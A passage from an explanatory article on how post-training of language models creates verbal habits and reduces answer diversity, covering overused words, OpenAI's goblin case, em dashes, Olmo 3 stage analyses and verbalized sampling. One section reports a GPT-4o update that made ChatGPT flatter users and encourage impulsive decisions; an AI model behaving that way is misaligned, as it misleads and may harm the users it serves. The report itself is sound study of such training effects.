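A simple test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 1%. But it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report this as highly significant, but their test compares 52.4% with zero rather than with the 50% expected by chance. The difference from 50% is only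 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. The preference may well be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it firmly.

"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact. Perhaps people already associated the word with chatbots, as they did with "delve".

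### How a small preference can grow

Even a preference this slight could matter, because training can enlarge it. By the preference formula in the first section, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of

$$\log\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx 0.096.$$

At the RLHF optimum, the odds of one text relative to another change by a factor of exp(reward gap/β), which here is

$$\left(\frac{0.524}{0.476}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

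With β = 0.1, this is 1.10 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 2.6. If the two versions of an abstract were equally likely before training, the one with more favourite words has a probability of 72% after training. Halving β to 0.05 gives a factor of 6.8 and a probability of 87%, even though the raters were nearly indifferent.

This calculation is only an illustration. It compares whole abstracts, which differ in many words at once and perhaps in other ways, so it can't show how much more often a model would write "underscore". The pairs were also extreme cases, and two ordinary answers would usually differ less. For the versions with "nuanced", the same calculation would reduce the odds to about a quarter, yet Meta's training made the word far more common. Either Meta's raters had different tastes from the people in this experiment, or something else made the model favour the word.

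### Other stages add favourite words too

Preference training may not be to blame for the overused words, since Llama's Instruct version also went through instruction tuning, training to use tools, and safety training. Juzek and Ward reply that none of these is known to cause overused words. That argument is weak because hardly anyone had looked, and models with published intermediate versions now provide evidence against it.

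In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word" about 200 times after each stage of training. The base model never picked "serendipity". SFT made it the most common answer, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. In some of them, an imaginary tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity". Those examples might be the source, but nobody has retrained the model without them. Two smaller models never gave the word in 50 attempts at each stage.

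Both stages seem to contribute to another habit, the "not X, but Y" construction. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version, which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Just over half of the 307 model uses they classified were correct but unnecessary, because the context gave no reason to reject X. The same was true of a third of the 33 human uses. For example, one model wrote that Messi's World Cup title was not because he had finally won, though nobody had reduced it to that.

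The construction became more frequent after SFT in all five open model families examined, and again after DPO in the two with a published DPO version. In the preference data for those two, the preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely to contain it than the rejected ones. Three of five reward models also tended to score "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth showed the same tendency weakly, and the fifth showed the opposite one.

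Peng and colleagues did not retrain any model, so they can't say which data caused the increases. Training raised the open models' use of the construction from a very low level, and most of them still used it much less than people do. The increases therefore don't explain why commercial models use it so heavily.

### Two cases from inside OpenAI

Outsiders usually have to guess which reward caused a model's habit, but OpenAI has twice published an explanation for habits in its own models. In the first case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this reward had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.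 Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers found the tone slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Because the update included several changes, the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

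The second case involved the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed.

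The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From these two figures, the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

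$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

The instructions explain part of this, since they invite whimsical language. To find out why the habit kept growing, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning to the same task, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI has not published how much higher.

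That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. They didn't necessarily become equally common. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 6% with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.06% without them, both rates would have tripled.

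OpenAI's explanation for the spread is a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins. The model then writes more of them, and some of its answers become SFT data for later training, which makes the word more probable still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

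OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction for Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

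This is unusually good evidence about a commercial model because the investigators could inspect the rewards and the training data. But it is OpenAI's own account and doesn't include the underlying counts. OpenAI also didn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblin references disappeared.

### When a habit leaves its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately recreated part of the problem. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers containing the word "goblin", all under the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Then they tested the models under other system prompts.

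After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After training under a playful mentor's prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where goblins appeared 61.9 percentage points more often than under others. Habits generally spread more to other prompts when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Across the Qwen models, trained on four different habits, the correlation between distance from the default state and how narrowly a habit was confined to its training prompt was 0.72.

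The history of training also affected whether the goblin habit stayed with the prompt it was learned under. When a model first learned the habit without a system prompt and then trained on it again under a special prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Goblins learned under OpenAI's Nerdy prompt could have spread beyond it in a similar way once goblin-filled answers entered the general SFT data. The comparison is loose, because these models imitated examples full of goblins, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward.

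The experiment also suggests a fix that doesn't require a list of banned creatures. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to the original model's. With this penalty, the Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under other prompts.

### Does the loop run by itself?

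Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether training on a model's own text is enough to strengthen a habit. If it were, every small tic would eventually take over. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They first gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a few examples. The model then wrote new answers, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and repeated the cycle. A GPT model scored each generation from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait.

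With SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted 20 cycles without getting stronger. Growth was rare and hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up that began with 24 examples, but faded when the researchers used 26. It didn't grow in any of ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds. In a version that trained base models on free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

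DPO gave a different result when the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, if each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but mostly didn't if each cycle restarted from the original model.

The calculation with β shows why continuing matters. Suppose raters keep the same slight preference and each round multiplies the odds of the favoured text by 2.6. If every round starts from the last round's model, the factor is 6.8 after two rounds and about 18 after three. If every round restarts from the original model, it remains 2.6. (In the experiment the preferred answers also changed from cycle to cycle, so the match is not exact.)

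As a trait grew stronger, the model's writing usually became less coherent. Some SFT models that became extremely superstitious wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. The DPO models remained readable, but their sentences became short and repetitive. One bliss model, trained with β = 0.1, wrote, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore. You're not broken."

This suggests that recycling answers as SFT data would mostly preserve the goblin habit, and that the habit needed a reward to keep growing. The loop OpenAI describes does begin with a reward, so the two accounts are compatible. But Roe and colleagues studied broad traits in fairly small experiments, and a single word may behave differently. SFT alone made "serendipity" a favourite from very few examples, and the lighthouses in Olmo 3's stories came from a small minority of its training stories.

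### Em dashes, which training can also remove

Training can weaken a habit as well as install one. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by 12 post-trained models. Each model wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, and ten more with an instruction to write plain prose without markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text with ordinary characters such as # and *. The table shows some of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words.

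| Writer | No restriction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human essays | 3.23 | – |

GPT-5.4 used far fewer em dashes than the older GPT-4.1. Ten essays per model is a small sample, but the gap is too large for that to matter much, and a second run gave rates of 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 11.51 for GPT-4.1. The human average is much less reliable. It comes from eight published essays, whose rates ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 falls within the human range.

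The drop could partly reflect different pretraining data. Llama 3.1 8B allows a cleaner comparison. The base version wrote four em dashes in roughly 8,000 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the Instruct version wrote none in roughly 9,000. These counts are small, but the Instruct version also wrote none in about 20,000 further words in the main test. In this family, post-training seems to have eliminated the occasional use of em dashes.

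Freeburg suggests that the em dash habit starts with markdown, which is common in pretraining data and uses hyphens to separate items and sections. A model could carry this way of marking boundaries over into prose, where post-training then strengthens or suppresses it. Instructions to avoid markdown might miss the em dash because it is also normal punctuation. GPT-4.1 fits this explanation well, and it still wrote 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when told explicitly not to use them. Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes when told only to avoid markdown, which fits the explanation badly.

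Other explanations are that the models learned the habit from nineteenth-century books, or that raters think em dashes look educated. The markdown theory is hard to refute, as Freeburg concedes, because it can attribute any rate of em dashes, high or low, to post-training. A better test would check whether a model pretrained on text with very little markdown writes few em dashes before post-training.

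## Olmo 3: where variety is lost, stage by stage

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders have to guess which stage of post-training changed it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3 after every stage, together with its training data. Karouzos and colleagues used these intermediate versions to find out at which stage a model's answers to the same prompt become alike.

### Three routes from one base model

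All the models studied have 7 billion weights and descend from the same base model. The Think route produces a reasoning model through SFT on the reasoning texts of the two teacher models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces an assistant that answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Its six versions differ in the kind of task rewarded and the length of training.

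The 15 tasks included summaries, short programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. For the Think models, the researchers deleted the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job, and it gives four answers: "Take the job", "You should accept the offer", "Turn the job down" and "You should reject the offer". The four answers are all worded differently, but they contain only two pieces of advice.

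The first measure, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), concerns wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Treating each word as a token, the four answers contain 17 words, of which 10 are different, a ratio of 0.59. This plain ratio is unfair to long texts because words recur as a text grows, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows it falling steadily with length. EAD instead divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number we would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V:

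$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}.$$

For a text as short as 17 words, the denominator is almost exactly 17, so the score stays at 0.59. Karouzos and colleagues average the scores for runs of one to five tokens.

The second measure concerns meaning. A separate network called SBERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for two answers that give the same advice and 0.6 for two that give opposite advice, since those are still about the same job. Two of the six pairs then have a distance of 0.1 and four have a distance of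 0.4, so the average is 0.30.

The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a table with one row and one column per answer, divides by the number of answers K, and takes the eigenvalues λ, which roughly show how much of the content lies along each independent direction:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

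The eigenvalues for the job answers are 0.775, 0.175, 0.025 and 0.025. They give a score of 2.0, which fits the two pieces of advice. The score for sixteen answers can range from 1, if they are identical, to 16, if they are completely unrelated. According to *The Vendi Score* (2022), doubling the number of separate groups in a sample doubles the score.

The last measure comes from *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022). A classifier estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The diversity score is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts). A perfect classifier would find that two pairs of job answers imply each other and four contradict each other, which gives 1 − (2 − 4)/6 = 1.33. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The method is rough for long answers because it matches sentences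 by position, first with first and second with second, even when they address different points.

SBERT distance and the Vendi score usually agree, but they use the same embeddings, so they aren't independent evidence. Embeddings also only moderately predict what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers. Similarity between whole-answer embeddings, from a newer network than SBERT, correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same network raised the correlation to 0.61.

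### The losses at each stage

This table shows how much each stage changed the SBERT distance, in percent of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were as varied as 3.4 completely different answers. The score was about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models, and 1.3 for Think on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

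Earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages: SFT, DPO or the reward stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no method has a fixed effect, because the same sequence of methods reduced variety by different amounts at different stages when the data differed. They attribute the steep early drop in Think's variety to having only two teachers.

The Instruct row is harder to interpret because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, says this choice raised benchmark scores. Over the model's full training sequence, the distance fell by 62 points in the first round of SFT, rose by 24 in the second, and then fell by 23 and 5 in the next two stages. The second round of SFT increased the distance on 13 of the 15 tasks.

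SFT lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another, which is good evidence that it has no fixed effect. This is weaker evidence that the data caused the difference, because the two rounds also started from very different models. Perhaps almost any new examples would have raised diversity in a model that had just become so uniform. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't test this by swapping the datasets, because they compared published models and didn't train any themselves.

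The losses behind these averages also vary widely between tasks. On one set of news summaries, Instruct lost 20 points at SFT and 53 at DPO. On stories, it lost 49 at SFT and only 9 at DPO. The larger loss came at SFT on nine of the 15 tasks, so Instruct's loss of variety can't generally be attributed to DPO.

An experiment by Springer and colleagues shows that the training method also affects variety, even when the fine-tuning answers are the same. They pretrained models on documents that began with short labels for topic, field and people mentioned. During SFT, labels also came before the answers, but the models received no training to predict them, so the way they generated labels stayed as it was after pretraining. Given a new prompt, such a model first writes labels and then an answer to match. On a story task, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary fine-tuned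 model with 2.5 billion weights and its base model. The narrow fine-tuning data could still shape how the model answered, but had much less influence on what it wrote about.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of its versions had changed little in other ways too. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The kind of reward made some difference. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one of the two code versions, whose programs were graded pass or fail on tests, kept 88%. The other code version trained for longer and kept more, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

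### Better stories that resemble one another

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to 6.9 completely different stories and higher than on any other task. Think and Instruct both scored 2.6, and the SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in both routes. But the judging model (GPT-4.1 mini) preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Think already won 96.8% of its comparisons after SFT, while RL-Zero kept all of the variety and won only about half.

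Meanwhile EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, which Karouzos and colleagues read as more varied wording for much the same content. Part of the rise may come from less repetition within each story. EAD counts n-grams over all 16 stories together, so a story that repeats itself lowers the score just as much as two stories that share phrases. The base model had its lowest EAD scores on the four tasks with the longest answers, as we would expect if it fell into loops like GPT-2's. Its score for stories also rose to 0.36 with the sampling settings its developers recommend. Loops would also help to explain why the base model lost so often.

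On value questions from a collection called PRISM, the two measures of meaning gave different results. Think's SBERT distance fell by 78%, but its contradiction score was 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09 and above Instruct's 0.95. Think's answers closely resembled each other but still tended to contradict one another. The model may be presenting several legitimate views, or it may simply be inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which.

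### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a model gets a sum wrong in eight different ways and then learns to get it right, its answers become more alike. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the SBERT distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones.

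On GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.094, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the finished Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. By this calculation, about 65% of the narrowing also occurred among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. The next table shows the same calculation for all six tasks.

| Task | Base, all / correct | Instruct, all / correct | Narrowing also found among correct answers |
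|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable limits (IFEval) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

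Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. IFEval is highest and HumanEval lowest in both sets of figures, but the two sets differ on MBPP. The HumanEval figure is also uncertain, because the base model solved few of these problems and the paper gives its accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. More generally, a problem counts towards the second measurement only if the model solved it at least twice, so the base model's correct answers come from an easier set of problems than Instruct's.

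*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compares the variety of a model's moves in games with the most variety that perfect play allows. If a position has three equally good moves, a perfect player can choose evenly among them, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. This ceiling is often well above zero. When the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to play, its entropy mostly fell far below the ceiling within the first few passes over the data, much faster than its play improved.

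For mathematics, embeddings may reflect wording more than approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering backgrounds whether pairs of correct solutions took the same approach. Because of wording alone, two solutions with the same approach could differ more, in n-grams and in embeddings, than two with different approaches. Lee and colleagues then had a GPT model sort solutions by approach, and its judgments matched the human ones 85% of the time. Sixteen correct solutions by a Qwen model with 3 billion weights covered 2.30 approaches on average before reinforcement learning and 1.79 after it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the number fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Reinforcement learning without SFT may therefore narrow a model's methods more than RL-Zero's 93% suggests.

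This narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra, Think without its reasoning and the mathematics version of RL-Zero both got about 49% right on a single attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as far apart as Think's, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt per problem (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower when one success in 16 attempts was enough (95.7% to 98.2%).

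### Switching off the reasoning

A reasoning model's answers might be alike because its long reasoning reaches the same conclusion on every attempt. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task.

Their numbers fit that claim on most tasks, but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the SBERT distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The summaries also got worse. On the first news set, the rate at which the judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the extra variety may therefore just be different mistakes.

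Over the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning still lowered the model's HumanEval score from 87.7% to 55.6%. So outside summaries, the uniformity of the answers seems to come from the trained weights, and asking the model to answer directly won't undo it. The test doesn't show whether the reasoning itself varied, because the researchers deleted it before measuring.

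### One size and one temperature

All of these figures come from 7B models. Springer and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and found that, as size increased, the settings, genres and characters' names in stories became more varied in base models but less varied in tuned ones. If Olmo followed the same pattern, the gap between base and tuned models would be wider at 70B.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0 with a stricter top-p limit. Departing from the recommended settings lowered the base model's SBERT distance by 11% on average, much less than the 62% lost at Think's SFT stage. The recommended settings would have made the base model more varied, so the losses would have looked larger.

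Raising the temperature of the post-trained models would probably not restore much useful variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 models and found that the models put too much probability on a few valid continuations, with a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones. A higher temperature samples more of both from that tail, much as it did with text-davinci-002.

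### Fine-tuning can also add variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. They argue that SFT does not inherently reduce diversity, but raises or lowers it towards that of the training data.

The collision ratio compares the diversity of a model's answers with that of people's, using the probability that two independent answers match. If people choose answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two of their answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model chooses them with probabilities 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108, two of its answers match with probability 0.57. The collision ratio is then 0.57 / 0.38 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

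They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and after about 3,000 examples all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. One Qwen model began near 1 on an American survey, but a small amount of data raised its ratio to 2.2 before it recovered. Exact matches between programs are too rare to count, so the researchers compared the programs' structure. Two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and all four moved towards 1.

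Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this has to happen if the imitation becomes good enough. With C for the probability of a match, p for the people and q for the model,

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.12, so the gap can be at most 0.35. The actual gap is 0.19. SFT reduces this same divergence, so a model that imitates its data almost perfectly must also be about as varied as the data.

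The two results are compatible because they use different reference points. Karouzos and colleagues compare a model with its base version, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the source of its training answers. Olmo's large loss of variety at the first SFT stage could come from faithfully imitating two teachers whose answers vary little, and its partial recovery in Instruct fits a move to a broader set of sources. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither group measured how varied Olmo's training answers were. It also agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that models became less varied as they fitted their fine-tuning data more closely and as the number of examples grew.

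Preference training is different because its optimum does not reproduce anyone's answers. In the example from the first section, the model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earns a reward of 1 for answer A, and the RLHF optimum is 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108. More data of the same kind would bring training closer to that optimum, where the collision ratio is 1.5 rather than 1.

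## The preference for familiar text and the convergence of different models

At the RLHF optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before RLHF. So if raters cared only about quality, preference training would not reduce a model's variety among equally good jokes or stories. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also reward familiarity, which favors the more familiar of two equally good answers. They call this typicality bias. It would fit older findings in psychology that people come to like what they see often and judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better.

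### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own probabilities to measure familiarity, because pretraining gives ordinary text a high probability. The reward then has two parts:

$$r=u+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here u is the answer's actual quality and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum from the first section gives

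$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\left(\frac{u+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{u}{\beta}\right),$$

because exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref to the power α/β. Among equally good answers the last factor is the same for all, so it disappears in the rescaling. What remains is the old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as a temperature below 1, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the weights.

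If the three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits, even though nobody thought the first answer was better.

The derivation uses one model both as the starting point and as the measure of familiarity. In practice, RLHF usually starts from the SFT model, which may already be biased toward certain outputs.

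This mechanism can only strengthen existing preferences. It fits West and Potts' random-number results, where the base models already picked 7 most often, but it can't explain the preference for "serendipity", which the OLMo base model never picked.

### Do raters have this taste?

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. For Llama, an answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose from about 41% when it was one standard deviation less familiar than the other answer to about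 59% when it was one standard deviation more familiar.

Equal correctness doesn't mean equal quality, though. A more probable answer may also be clearer or better organised, and raters should reward that.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so some answers may have been preferred because they were correct. GPT-4 made the judgments in one dataset, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

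The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, while the test used the average per token. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the sum. With β = 0.1, the power is then 1.06, which would turn probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. For a one-token answer, such as a random number, the power would be 6.7. The measured bias therefore explains a fixation on one number much better than a run of similar stories.

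The timing of the loss of diversity also limits how much of it raters' preference for familiar text can explain. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and measured the average distance in meaning between the continuations. The distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred before preference training began. Raters' tastes could have caused that part only indirectly, for example by influencing which answers went into the SFT data.

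Yun, An and colleagues propose in *The Price of Format* that the marker tokens of the chat format are another cause. They found that these tokens restrict what a model writes, even at a high temperature. This agrees with the behaviour of text-davinci-002, which spread its random numbers fairly evenly in an imitation Python session but not in a chat.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

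If training has made one joke about coffee by far the most likely reply, the model will mostly repeat it when asked for a joke again. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for five jokes and the probability of each. The most likely reply to that request is a set of different jokes, and asking for probabilities should push the model towards the range of jokes it learned in pretraining.

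When asked to name a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave a list of states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten attempts came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12).

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

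| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once rather than from the probabilities, which mattered more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later reported less favourable results for verbalized sampling. It compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the valid answers after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The probabilities therefore seem unnecessary when the aim is to list every answer.

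Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the writing. Asking for several answers at once lowered the grades slightly, and less so for larger models. Letting the model reason first kept quality high and increased variety further. The extra variety also helped when the researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,000 mathematics problems written by GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with problems from direct requests, 34.3% with problems requested in lists, and 36.1% with problems requested in lists with probabilities.

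On the Tülu poems, verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30% after every stage of post-training. After DPO, it retained 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests. Much of the variety missing from the responses to direct requests was evidently still in the weights.

### Changing the training instead

Other remedies change the training, so that users don't need a special prompt. Springer and colleagues start from the idea that a reply depends on two things, what to write about and how to write it. With z for the subject matter, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

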